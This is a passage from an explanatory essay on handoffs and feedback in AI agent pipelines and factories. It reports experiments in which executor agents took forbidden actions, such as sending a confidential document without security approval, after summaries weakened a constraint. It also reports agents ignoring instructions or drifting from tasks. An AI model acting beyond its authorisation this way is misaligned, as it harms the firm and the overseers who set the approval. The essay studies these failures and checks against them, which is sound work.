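| Fallback | 10.9% |
| Stop status | 0.0% |
| All four fields | 0.0% |

Telling the executor that the approval was missing made little difference, but telling it to stop prevented every forbidden action. Restoring the fallback also replaced the handoff's recommended action with a safe one, and that replacement probably explains much of the restoration's effect.

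The stop label worked so well partly because the executor's instructions were to treat the handoff as authoritative, choose a safe alternative if there was an explicit blocker, and continue despite a mere caveat. An executor that could look up the policy might have noticed the problem even if the handoff was badly written. But a real executor could also go wrong in more ways than a fixed list of actions allows. The simulated approvals also never changed. In a real company, an executor that knows only that it must stop would not know whom to ask for approval or when it could start again, so the other three fields would matter more than they did here.

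### A good result from a damaged handoff

A builder who checks only the final action can miss that a constraint was weakened in the handoff. In another test, Sun and colleagues kept the same 64 handoffs but told the executor to check for visible authorisation before acting. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 per cent, though the constraint was still weakened in 95.3 per cent of the handoffs.

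The check worked as well as a repair for that one decision, but like re-drying damp boards, it left the upstream mistake in place. A damaged handoff can also cause more trouble than a damp board, because software can copy it. If the pipeline saves the handoff as a record of the reviewer's decision, an agent that reads it a month later may have no instruction to check for authorisation, and the reviewer's original finding may be many steps back in the trace.

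Light summaries weakened the constraint in a quarter of episodes but caused no forbidden actions, so a test that scored only actions would not have detected the damage. To find it, a tester has to compare the handoff with what the earlier agent had established. It also helps to give the same handoff to different executors, since a cautious one may do the right thing for reasons unrelated to the text.

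### Two agents with half the facts each

An executor that reads a one-way handoff cannot ask its writer what a vague sentence means. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of agents that could ask each other anything. They used 32 kinds of puzzle and gave each agent part of the information. In one puzzle, each agent sees a maze with about half its squares hidden, and their two views together show enough to find the way through. The agents exchange messages until one ends the conversation with an answer or they reach a limit of 50 exchanges.

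The *collaboration tax* is the difference between the score of one agent that has all the information and the score of two copies of the same model that have to share it. The researchers usually give it as a fraction of the single agent's score:

$$\text{relative tax} = \frac{s_{\text{one agent}} - s_{\text{pair}}}{s_{\text{one agent}}}.$$

Eleven models from seven providers attempted each kind of puzzle 50 times, for a total of 17,600 conversations. On average, pairs scored 28 per cent lower than the single agent. The researchers also gave one agent both partial views, still separate, to see whether the difficulty lay in combining them.

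| | Finding paths | Tracing relationships | Satisfying constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, complete information | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| One agent, both partial views | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Two agents, one view each | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Average relative tax | 44% | 24% | 15% |

A single agent could combine the two views with almost no loss, so 80 to 86 per cent of the drop came from dividing the work between two agents. Performance fell most on path puzzles, probably because one wrong step spoils the rest of a route, while a wrong answer about one family relationship doesn't necessarily affect the others.

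The researchers sorted the failures into four stages of a conversation. Each example in the table comes from a different pair of agents.

| Stage | What the agents should do | How one pair failed |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | State only facts that one of them can see | One agent swapped rows and columns and reported walls that did not exist |
| Querying | Ask for the facts they lack | For seven turns the agents announced clues without asking for any, and got 1 answer in 12 right |
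| Integration | Write down the combined picture before proposing an answer | The agents agreed on one move through a maze, and then stopped |
| Re-derivation | Work through the partner's answer before accepting it | One agent drew a map with a wall across its own route and ended the conversation in the same message |

In two-thirds of the failed conversations, the agents missed at least two of these stages. In 13 per cent, they completed all four and still failed, so the stages do not account for every failure. A language model applied the labels, which matched those of four human experts fairly well on a sample of 100 conversations, though less well for re-derivation.

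Adding four instructions to the agents' prompt, one for each stage, recovered about 38 per cent of the loss. Recovery fell to 10 per cent without the instruction to recompute the partner's answer, and to 18 per cent without the instruction to ask a question. Leaving out the instruction to write a combined picture made little difference, although in ordinary conversations the lack of such a picture was the best single predictor of a large loss. The agents may have built the picture anyway once they had to ask and recompute. These estimates are rough, with margins of about 14 points either way. The average number of turns in a conversation fell from 18 to 16, although the messages got longer.

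Stronger models lost much less. GPT-5 scored 0.99 on its own and 0.93 with a copy of itself, while the weakest models lost about half their score. On the constraint puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the best models of December 2026 would probably lose less on puzzles like these. But a pipeline often uses cheap models for some of its stages. When GPT-5 worked with the small GPT-4.1-nano, the pair scored 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which model spoke first. That is well above the 0.35 scored by two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, but below the 0.93 scored by two copies of GPT-5.

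The figure of 28 per cent comes from puzzles that one agent can usually solve alone. Splitting them could bring little benefit, so the figure is not an estimate of what companies lose by using several agents. A company might divide a large software project because no single agent can do it well, and the gain from specialising may then exceed the loss from handing work on. In a one-way pipeline, however, the loss could be greater than in the puzzles, because the coder cannot question the planner unless the builder provides a way to.

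The same four stages would apply to code. A coder should name the file or test run that supports a claim, and ask what a colleague's function returns before relying on its name. The agents should write down how their changes fit together before editing, and a reviewer should redo the reasoning before approving it. Sun and colleagues expect these habits to help outside puzzles, but have not yet tested them there. They also expect the most troublesome stage to vary with the kind of work.

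### How often the trouble lies between agents

Both of these studies created the conditions for failure. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, instead studied what goes wrong when agents simply try to do their work. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, they read traces of existing systems and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. The current version of the study covers 1,642 traces from seven widely used agent frameworks.

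| Group | Share of failures | Examples, with their share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Ignoring the task's instructions (11.8%) |
| Between agents | 32.3% | Drifting away from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the work | 23.5% | Wrong checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

By this classification, about a third of failures therefore arose between agents, but this group includes failures that need not involve a handoff. Its largest type, with 13.2 per cent of all failures, is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which could happen to an agent working alone. The two types most like a bad handoff, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, together account for less than 3 per cent.

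Damaged handoffs may be more common than that, because they can be classified as other kinds of failure. If an executor sends the vendor summary without approval, somebody reading the trace could reasonably record that it ignored the task's instructions, or that nobody checked its work. If the executor happens to do the right thing anyway, a study of failures won't include the handoff. *Maat* (2026), a proposal for automatic checks between agents, points out that the shares have also changed as the Berkeley researchers revised their work.

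Missing checks can do considerable harm in a chain. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied the Berkeley categories to another agent system, found that failures of checking strongly predicted failure of the whole task.

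The shares may differ when the agents belong to different companies. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that each Berkeley system had a shared workspace and a central program to direct the agents. Without these, some types of failure, such as losing the shared conversation history, cannot occur, but others can. An agent may never discover that another has the skill it needs, delegate a job and then not use the result, or change the scope of a job while passing it on.

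### What the agent protocols standardise

Some failures between agents are failures of format. *MASLab* (2025) tested a system called AgentVerse with a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, and found that 22 to 57 per cent of its failures, depending on the set of questions, happened because the model did not write in the required format. Larger models make fewer such mistakes, but companies that want their agents to work together still have to agree on a format. By late 2026 they had two widely supported standards, which do different jobs.

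The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, such as a calendar or a customer database. A program called a server offers the tools and describes what each does and what input it needs. An application that follows the standard can use any such server without custom code. The latest version came out on 28 July 2026. In *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), who lead the protocol's development, report close to half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main software kits.

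The new version removed sessions, in which the server kept track of a connection from one request to the next. This makes large systems easier to run, because any copy of a server can answer any request. It also means that a request that depends on something the application established earlier has to include it or refer to where it is stored.

The *Agent2Agent protocol* (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, connects agents to one another. Ghumare, in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*, lists four things that it standardises:

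- An *agent card* describes what an agent can do and how to contact it.
- A *task* is a piece of work that one agent gives another, with a status that both can follow.
- A *message* is something the agents write to each other during the work.
- An *artifact* is the finished output, such as a document.

A customs agent at one firm could use these to find a shipping agent at another, ask it to book a container and receive the booking, even if the firms built their agents with different software. Version 1.0 became final in March 2026. In August the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which also looks after MCP. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports support from more than 150 organisations and the main cloud providers, but Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, found that only five of 22 AI firms use it.

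One principle in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is "opaque execution", under which agents cooperate without sharing their plans, reasoning or tools. Like Parnas's information hiding, this lets a firm rebuild its agent without disrupting its partners, and keep its methods secret. But a receiving agent then has to judge the work only by the messages and artifacts it receives.

### What they leave open

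A message that calls the security review a formality can be valid under A2A, because the protocol specifies the message's form and leaves its meaning to the agents. The Mars Climate Orbiter's corrected files likewise had the right format but the wrong unit. A2A can mark a task as waiting for input or authorisation, which is close to a stop label. But that status applies only while the task is in progress, and does not bind an agent that later reads a summary of the work.

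The Berkeley traces also suggest that a common format does not by itself prevent coordination failures. The agents in each system shared a framework, so they could read one another's messages, but they still failed to ask for clarification and drifted off their tasks. Cemri and colleagues conclude that standards such as MCP and A2A will not prevent these failures on their own.

Neither protocol yet has a complete way to show who authorised what, which the executor would need to tell whether an approval came from the security reviewers. The cloud data company Eon ran into this problem when it moved three of its specialist agents behind A2A. Its engineer reports in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol did not carry the requester's identity, or enough information about an answer's origins for someone else to check it. Eon would choose A2A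 again, because the alternative was to design a separate interface for each agent.

MCP's permission system assumes that a person approves access in a web browser. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) makes it a priority to support agents that act for an absent user or pass on part of their authority to other agents. A standard for this could prove that an agent has permission to send a document, but it would not stop another agent from summarising "send only after review" as "review recommended".

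Builders can fill some of the gap themselves. A2A messages can contain structured data, so two firms could agree to include the four fields in every handoff with an unmet condition and to treat the stop status as binding. Software could then reject any handoff with an empty field before the next agent reads it. *Maat* proposes automatic checks of this kind, along with checks that names and other details stay the same across handoffs.

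The missing-approval experiments give an idea of how well a check for all four fields might work. Sun and colleagues had five language models judge 240 handoffs without telling them how each had been produced. Requiring all four fields would have rejected 98 per cent of the handoffs from the groups meant to damage or only partly repair the constraint, but also 32 per cent of those from the groups meant to preserve it. Sending back a sound handoff does little harm compared with releasing a confidential document, so a company might accept that many false alarms. But the check could not detect a false entry, such as a claim that the security reviewers had already approved. The software would have to look up the approval in the company's records to catch that.

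## Feedback from later stages in factories and supply chains

A stage learns from an interface what later stages will need, and learns from feedback how its work turned out, including problems that nobody thought to specify in advance. If a fitter rings the sawmill in March to complain that "some of the drawers have come apart", the sawmill can't do much with that feedback. It needs to know which boards went into those drawers, so that it can look up when they left the kiln. It also needs to know how the joints failed, because a joint that opened as the wood shrank suggests a problem with the drying, while one that split under a heavy load may not. And the feedback has to come sooner, because by March the sawmill has dried several more months of boards in the same way.

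### Delay and batch size

Suppose a machine drills one part a minute, and its bit slips, putting every hole in the wrong place. The operator can't see this, but workers at the next stage notice when they try to bolt on another part. If the parts travel in eight-hour batches and the bit slips at the start of one, the machine has made 480 bad parts before the next stage gets any of them. With ten-minute batches, it has made 10. Batches already waiting at the next stage make the delay longer. If five eight-hour batches are ahead in the queue, the machine makes another 2,400 bad parts while the next stage works through them.

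Delay also makes the cause harder to find. If something about the machine changes every hour, such as the operator or the supply of metal, a complaint after ten minutes leaves at most one or two recent changes to suspect, while a complaint after eight hours leaves about eight, unless the parts are still in the order they were made. By then the slipped bit may also be in the scrap bin.

Small batches have a cost too, because somebody has to move each one and perhaps reset the machine. Let a batch last $T$ minutes and cost $K$ pounds to set up and move, and let each bad part cost $d$ pounds. If the machine goes wrong once every $M$ minutes on average, at a random point in a batch, about half a batch is bad each time. The cost per minute and the cheapest batch length are then

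$$\frac{K}{T} + \frac{dT}{2M}, \qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{2KM}{d}}.$$

If the machine goes wrong once in ten eight-hour days and a bad part costs £5, eight-hour batches are cheapest when $K$ is £120, and ten-minute batches only when $K$ is about 5 pence. The formula leaves out the cost of storing parts, which is another reason to keep batches small. Even so, a factory that wants quick feedback has to make its batches cheap to set up and move.

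*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) describes a division of an American carmaker that cut these delays drastically. Its factories made electronic components and kept large stocks between machines so that a breakdown at one would not stop the next. A machine could therefore make many defective parts before anyone downstream found them. A new manufacturing manager followed one product through a factory and found that it took 18 days, of which people or machines spent about two hours (0.5 per cent) working on it.

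Between 1988 and 1995, the division reduced the average time a product spent in the factory from about 15 days to less than one. Quality improved, and smaller stocks freed enough floor space that the division no longer needed two of five planned factories. Faster feedback was probably only part of the reason, since the division also trained nearly all its operators and supervisors in a new method of managing production.

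### The cord at Toyota

Toyota built its production system around short delays between a fault and its discovery. Toyota's *Production System* explains that each process keeps only a minimum stock of finished parts and replaces them as the next process takes them. Machines stop by themselves when they detect a fault. Workers who notice one pull a cord, which lights a board called an *andon* and brings help. Toyota UK describes the aim as passing on only products that meet the quality standard. When the checks work, people discover a fault within minutes, while the worker and the tools involved are still there.

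In 2007, BBC News' *The triumph of lean production* described a worker at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, who pulled the cord because a seatbelt fitting would not screw in properly. Five colleagues gathered and soon found the cause. Workers at the plant pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, compared with twice a week at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. BBC News attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. The plants made different vehicles, and the figures don't show how many faults each plant had, but workers in a whole truck plant very likely noticed more than two problems a week.

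When a worker pulls the cord, the line usually keeps moving for a while. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes Toyota's description of the line continuing to a fixed position while a supervisor hurries over to help, and stopping there only if they have not solved the problem. If every one of Georgetown's 2,000 weekly pulls had stopped the line for a minute, it would have stood still for 33 hours a week, compared with 100 minutes if one in twenty had.

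The fixed position also lowers the cost of false alarms. Suppose a fault that workers miss costs £100 to repair later. If each pull stopped the line at a cost of £50, pulling the cord would be worthwhile only when the chance of a fault was at least 50 per cent. If a pull costs only £2 of a supervisor's time, it is worthwhile at a 2 per cent chance, even though 49 of every 50 such pulls will be false alarms. Scolding workers for false alarms undoes some of this benefit, because they will then report fewer of the faults they suspect.

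Stops reduce output more when there is little stock between stages, because a stop at one stage soon halts the others. If each of ten stages stops independently for 2 per cent of the time, and any stop halts the whole line, the line runs only 82 per cent of the time. Before the electronics factories began their improvement programme, shortages left machines idle whenever materials managers cut the stocks, and the plant managers demanded the stocks back. Reducing stock speeds up feedback, but the factory also has to use that feedback to make its machines more reliable.

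### Faults that cross departments

Some faults, such as a loose seatbelt, are visible on the assembly line, but others appear only when the customer drives the car. MacDuffie and Pil, in *The International Assembly Plant Study*, discuss a comparison of car plants based on defects that owners reported after three months. A plant that makes a car a minute for 16 hours a day builds about 60,000 more cars in those three months. The comparison was part of a large research programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which concluded that the best plants owed their advantage to "lean" methods like Toyota's. Plants use these methods together, so the comparison doesn't show how much quick feedback contributed.

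The researchers counted water leaks, paint defects and some electrical faults as within an assembly plant's control. MacDuffie (1997), in *The Road to "Root Cause"*, followed the same kinds of problems through three car plants. Every assembly plant has them, they can start in several places, and people from different departments have to work together to solve them. Water on the floor of a car, for instance, might have come through a gap in a welded seam, a misaligned door or a crookedly fitted rubber seal.

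MacDuffie compared how the plants defined problems, analysed them and thought of solutions. People were better at finding root causes when their data captured several views of the same defect and when their organisation helped them develop a common language for discussing it. "Fuzzy" categories also helped. An inspector who has to record every leak as either "body" or "door seal" must assign a cause before anyone has investigated, and the department not named may never hear about the leak. It is more useful to record exactly where the water came in and leave the cause open.

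People also solved problems more effectively when the plant treated defects as a chance to learn rather than a threat, and when they saw a standard procedure as a starting point for further improvement. Three case studies can't show how much each of these conditions contributes, and a plant with good relations between departments may have all of them at once.

### The beer game

In a supply chain, the effects of a stage's decisions can also return to it in a form it doesn't recognize, as in the *beer distribution game*, which teachers at MIT developed for management students. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, each supplied by the next. Each week, customers order beer from the retailer, and each player fills orders from stock and decides how much to order from their supplier (or, at the factory, how much to brew). Holding a case costs $0.50 a week, and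 owing one to a customer costs $1. The players try to keep the team's total cost low, but they may not talk to each other. Beer arrives at least four weeks after a player orders it (three for the factory), and later if the supplier has run out.

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a 1987 working paper that became a journal article in 1989, Sterman analysed games in which customer orders rose from 4 cases a week to 8 in week 5 and stayed there. Nothing else changed. Sterman collected 48 games and kept the 11 with reliable records. The 44 players in those games included students and senior executives.

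The games typically went wrong in the same way. The retailer's stock fell, so the retailer ordered extra. Nothing arrived for weeks and the stock kept falling, so the retailer ordered extra again. The wholesaler saw an even larger jump in orders than the retailer had, and also ordered extra. When suppliers ran out, deliveries took longer, which led to still more orders. Then all the beer arrived at once, and orders collapsed. Customers' orders had risen by 4 cases, but the factory's rose by 28 on average, from 4 to a peak of 32. The teams' costs were ten times what a simple ordering rule could have achieved with the same information.

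Sterman found that a rule of this form explained about 71 per cent of the variation in a player's orders:

$$\text{order} = \text{expected demand} + \alpha\,(\text{target} - \text{stock} - \beta \times \text{beer on order}).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and $\beta$ is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. The best value for both was 1, but the average player's $\beta$ was 0.34. Sterman compares players who ignore earlier orders to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

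One factory player ordered enough each week to correct 65% of any shortfall in stock ($\alpha = 0.65$) and ignored orders that had not yet arrived ($\beta = 0$). With a shortfall of 20 cases, this rule adds 13 cases to the order in each of the three weeks before any arrive, or 39 in total. In the real game, this player's orders peaked at 50 cases a week and the stock later reached 69. Another factory player took full account of earlier orders. That player's distributor ordered even more erratically, but the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's. A single stage can therefore reduce the swings in orders without seeing more of the chain than the other stages do.

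After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then fell. They blamed the customers for their troubles, and some refused to believe the real figures. Many thought better forecasts would have helped, but a player who ignores the beer already on order will order too much even with a perfect forecast. The players received plenty of feedback as their stocks rose and fell, but it arrived weeks after the orders that had caused it and was mixed with the effects of other players' orders.

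### Sharing stock figures

Sterman's players didn't know whether demand would keep rising, so some of their extra orders may have been sensible caution. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed that uncertainty by telling all players that customers would order between 0 and 8 cases each week, with every number equally likely, and leaving a reminder on the board throughout the game. In theory, each player should then pass on the orders they receive.

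The game ran for 48 weeks with 44 business students in 11 chains. Another 44 students played the same game but could also see a chart of all four players' current stocks. The table shows the variance of the orders, which is their average squared distance from the mean. Customers' orders had a variance of about 7.

| | Own stock only | All stocks visible | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 | 6% |
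| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 | 9% |
| Distributor | 47.8 | 23.2 | 52% |
| Manufacturer | 58.0 | 36.4 | 37% |

Orders still swung more widely further up the chain, a pattern economists call the *bullwhip effect*. The chart did not stop players from ignoring beer they had ordered but not yet received. All 44 students without the chart did this, as did 42 of the 44 with it. Experience didn't prevent it either, since 15 of 16 logistics professionals did the same in an informal version of the game. Croson and Donohue had excluded another team of professionals, which performed worst of all, because its distributor and manufacturer had secretly cooperated.

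The distributors and manufacturers benefited most from the chart. A retailer already sees what customers buy, but without the chart, a manufacturer who gets an order for 30 cases can't tell whether the shops have run out of stock or the distributor has panicked.

If that explanation is right, players should gain from seeing the stocks of later stages but not those of earlier ones. Croson and Donohue (2005), in *Upstream versus downstream information and its impact on the bullwhip effect*, tested this with 96 MBA students. The average variance was 80.7 when players saw only their own stock, 55.1 when they also saw the stocks of earlier stages, and 30.1 when they also saw those of later stages. Again, distributors and manufacturers gained from seeing the stocks of later stages, while retailers and wholesalers did not gain significantly.

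The evidence for a benefit to the whole chain is weaker than these averages suggest. The paper reports a 4.4 per cent probability that chance alone would produce so large an advantage from downstream information, but its test statistic implies about 9 per cent. The evidence for distributors and manufacturers is stronger, with a probability of just under 3 per cent. Results also varied widely between groups of students. In the study with 44 students in each group, players who saw only their own stock had an average variance of about 33, close to that of the MBA students who had downstream information.

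*Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) describes two larger replications of the comparison with and without the chart. Among 260 students at the University of Texas at Dallas, the median variance was 17.6 with the chart and 20.5 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 224 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, it was 19.8 with the chart and 30.9 without it, a difference that was just statistically significant. Sharing stock figures probably helps, but a firm should not count on it to halve the variance, as it did for distributors in the first experiment.

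### Reacting to noise

In Croson and Donohue's games, demand went up and down only by chance, yet the players turned it into much larger swings further up the chain. People can also make random variation worse at a single machine, by correcting errors that are only chance. Suppose the sawmill has set its planer perfectly, but the thickness of each board still varies at random with variance $\sigma^2$. The joiner measures every board and reports the error at once. If the sawmill moves the planer by a fraction $k$ of each error to correct it, the variance of the boards settles at

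$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{2 - k}.$$

Correcting the full error every time ($k = 1$) doubles the variance, because each board has its own random error plus a needless correction for the previous board's error. Correcting a fifth of the error raises the variance by only 11 per cent. But if the planer really slips, a sawmill that corrects a fifth at a time needs about ten boards to remove nine-tenths of the error.

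Many factories instead leave a machine alone until a measurement falls more than three standard deviations from the target. If the errors follow a bell curve, a perfectly set machine then raises a false alarm about once in 370 measurements. But these factories respond more slowly to small faults. If the setting shifts by one standard deviation, the factory will measure 44 boards on average before it notices.

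More frequent checks shorten that wait but produce more false alarms. A factory that measures each of 100 machines every ten minutes makes 4,800 measurements in an eight-hour day, and about 13 will be false alarms even if nothing is wrong. Each false alarm takes time to investigate, and workers who investigate too many may stop taking real alarms seriously.

### Blaming the workers

Managers can also learn the wrong lesson from quick feedback if it covers only some of the effects of their decisions. Repenning and Sterman saw this in the carmaker's electronics division. Before the improvement programme, managers judged supervisors by how many units each worker produced per day. A staff member recalled telling supervisors to stop the line when a fifth of its output was garbage. They answered that they could meet their targets only by running "like crazy".

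The process begins when output falls short and a manager has to decide why. The manager can see the workers, but a worn tool or a poor procedure is harder to notice and may have caused the problem weeks earlier. The manager therefore tends to blame the workers and demands more effort. If they are already fully occupied, they can produce more only by skipping maintenance, training and attempts to fix the production process. Output rises within days, and the manager concludes that the workers had been slacking.

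Suppose a team spends one hour of an eight-hour day on maintenance and makes 100 parts in each of the other seven. If 5 per cent are faulty, it makes 665 good parts a day. Under pressure, the team drops the maintenance and makes 800 parts a day, 760 of them good. If the share of faulty parts then rises by one percentage point a week, it takes 12 weeks for the number of good parts to fall below 665. For almost three months, the manager sees higher output and has reason to think the pressure worked. When output finally drops, few people will connect it with a decision made months earlier, and the manager will probably apply more pressure.

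Workers can make the problem harder to see by hiding the shortcuts they take. *The Problem with Workarounds is that They Work*, a field study of a manufacturer adopting lean methods, examines the related question of why shortages persist when everybody suffers from them. A worker who borrows a missing part from another bench gets the day's work done, but the people who should have supplied it don't receive a complaint.

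Repenning and Sterman compared the successful factory programme with a less successful product development programme led by the same executive. Engineers were supposed to learn new design software and document their work for reuse by others, on top of their normal jobs. They dropped much of this extra work under pressure to meet launch dates. Senior managers attributed the failure to a lack of discipline, and one thought Western engineers were less disciplined than Japanese and German ones. Several managers in the factories, by contrast, said their programme had succeeded because they had stopped blaming people and started fixing problems.

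Feedback was also much slower in product development. Projects took years, so people judged the new process by personal experience and rumour, whereas people in the factories could see production times falling within the first year. This difference may explain the contrasting results just as well as the managers' attitudes do. The account relies mostly on 64 interviews at one company after both programmes had ended, when people already knew which had succeeded.

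Managers who blame the workers are sometimes right, but output would rise after a reprimand whether they were right or not. To find out, managers can record maintenance hours and the share of faulty parts along with output. If output rises while maintenance stays the same and faults don't increase, the workers probably did have effort to spare. If maintenance has stopped, the extra output comes at the expense of output in later months.

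## Feedback and credit in pipelines of AI agents

Within a single neural network, engineers have largely solved the problem of giving each stage feedback on how its output affected the final result. A network is a chain of layers, each of which works on the numbers it gets from the previous layer. *Backpropagation* starts from the final error and works backwards, with each layer passing back a measure of how much the error would change if that layer's input changed slightly.

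Suppose three layers each multiply their input by an adjustable weight. The input is 1 and the weights are 2, 3 and 0.5, so the layers' outputs are 2, 6 and 3. The right answer is 2, and the loss is the squared error, (3 − 2)² = 1. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs of the first two layers and $y$ is the final output, the effect of the first weight $w_1$ on the loss $\ell$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_2} \cdot \frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1} \cdot \frac{\partial h_1}{\partial w_1} = 2 \times 0.5 \times 3 \times 1 = 3.$$

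Raising $w_1$ by 0.01 therefore raises the loss by about 0.03. The last layer computes 2 × 0.5 = 1 and passes it back, and the middle layer multiplies it by 3. The resulting 3 and the first layer's own input are enough to determine which way to adjust that layer's weight. The method measures each layer's effect separately, and the effects of small changes roughly add up, so all the layers can learn at once without one layer's effect being mistaken for another's.

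The calculation needs slopes, and a pipeline of AI agents mostly doesn't have any. Nobody can make the word "must" one per cent weaker and measure the effect on the final program, and neither a search engine nor a compiler has a slope either. If another company owns one of the models, the calculation would also need that model's weights, which the company keeps secret.

### Tuning the whole pipeline

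*Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) surveys 26 of these substitutes and sorts them by whether the feedback comes as words or numbers and whether the method can rearrange the pipeline or only adjust its components. The table gives one example of each kind.

| | Feedback in words | Feedback in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arrangement | TextGrad: a language model criticises the result and suggests changes to each prompt | DSPy: software collects examples from high-scoring runs and adds them to the prompts |
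| Adjustable arrangement | ADAS: a language model writes new pipelines as Python code, guided by the scores of earlier ones | GPTSwarm: software adjusts the connections between agents to raise the score |

TextGrad imitates backpropagation most closely. One language model compares the final output with what it should have been and criticizes it. Another turns the criticism into advice for each component, starting with the last, and a third rewrites the prompts. For example, if the pipeline writes a program that deletes the accounts of customers who still owe money, the coder might be told "stop when a condition is not met", and the planner "state conditions as rules".

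This advice is a model's opinion about the cause, and a wrong opinion at a late stage can mislead the stages before it. Nobody has proved that repeating the advice settles on good prompts, although such proofs exist for some kinds of ordinary training. The number of model calls also grows with the number of components. A method called Trace avoids some of these problems by showing one model the relevant record of the run and having it update all the prompts together, but that model has to read much more text at once.

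Methods that learn from successful runs have a different weakness. SiriuS, for example, collects runs with good final scores and trains each agent on its own part of them. If the planner makes a mistake and the coder repairs it, the run still counts as a success, so the mistake goes into the planner's training data.

Builders may not need to rearrange their pipelines. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which better prompts produced gains more easily than new arrangements did. But most of the studies they review used standard questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, which provide little evidence about long projects that need real cooperation.

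All of these methods suit a single developer who can read every message and change most of the components. A company that buys part of its pipeline from another firm often can't do either.

### A forecast from the next agent

*Learning to Hand Off* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents IC-Q, a method for agents that each see only their own private state and the artifact they receive, often in simplified form. Each agent chooses which agent should get the work next. For each possible choice, it keeps an estimate of the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less.

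After a handoff, the receiving agent looks at what it has been given and finds the most promising of its own choices. It sends the estimated value of that choice, $b$, back to the previous agent, together with the time that has passed, $\tau$, and the reward collected in the meantime, $R$. The previous agent then adjusts its own estimate towards

$$R + \gamma^{\tau} b,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly future rewards lose value. Suppose a coder hands a program to a tester after two steps that cost 0.1 in total, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the tester forecasts a value of 0.8. The coder's target is

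$$-0.1 + 0.9^2 \times 0.8 = 0.548.$$

As in Denrell, Fang and Levinthal's model, repeated updates spread information about the final result back along the chain. The coder does not need to read the tester's prompts or reasoning.

Li and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error in these estimates. The error has three sources. The first is the *interface gap*, the harm done by what an agent cannot see in the artifact. The second is the neural network that stores the estimates, which may be unable to represent the right values exactly. The third is limited experience, and only this part of the error shrinks as the agents carry out more handoffs. It shrinks more slowly when the pipeline takes a long time to pass through all its possible situations.

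The interface gap contributes at most $2\alpha^2$ to the expected squared error, where

$$\alpha = \frac{\varepsilon + \bar\gamma \kappa \delta}{1 - \bar\gamma}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error an agent's limited view can cause in its estimate of the reward before the next handoff, $\delta$ is the largest error it can cause in the agent's prediction of what happens next, and $\kappa$ converts $\delta$ into units of reward. $\bar\gamma$ is the largest average weight on future value after one handoff. If $\bar\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\delta$ is zero, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 gives an $\alpha$ of 0.1, because the errors at successive handoffs add up.

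Suppose a drawer made from dry boards earns £8 and one made from damp boards earns £2, the joiner gets equal numbers of each, and drying costs 50 pence. If the joiner can't tell the boards apart, it will forecast £5 for every board. A sawmill that learned from these forecasts would conclude that drying wastes 50 pence. More deliveries would not help, because the joiner's forecasts can reflect only the differences it can see.

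### Tests of IC-Q

Li and colleagues gradually hid more of the artifact in a simulated pipeline with ten agents. The measured interface gap and the loss in performance rose together, with a correlation of about 0.92.

They also built a team of four agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, to answer multiple-choice mathematics questions. One agent opened and closed the discussion, one reasoned, one wrote the answer and one checked it. To decide who went next, each agent used only four yes-or-no facts: whether there was an answer, and whether anyone had changed it, checked it or judged it correct. The learned order matched the best of four hand-designed ones on each of three sets of questions, with accuracies of 83.6, 88.1 and 96.0 per cent. On the easiest set it left out the checker, which had been introducing errors. The four hand-designed orders were within 3 percentage points of one another, though,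 so a poor choice among them would have lowered accuracy only slightly.

In another test, 100 simulated routers learned to deliver every message even though each had information only about its own neighbourhood. This is less surprising, because that information was all a router needed.

The proof covers agents that learn only where to send their work, not agents that also learn to do the work better, as a sawmill choosing a drying time would need to. Li and colleagues tested that second case with six agents that represented parts of a computer processor and had to turn one set of numbers in memory into another. The agents succeeded on about 80 per cent of targets they had not met in training. That is encouraging, but the task was small and artificial, and the proof does not handle the way the agents' estimates of their own actions and of their successors change together.

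### Replaying a run with one message changed

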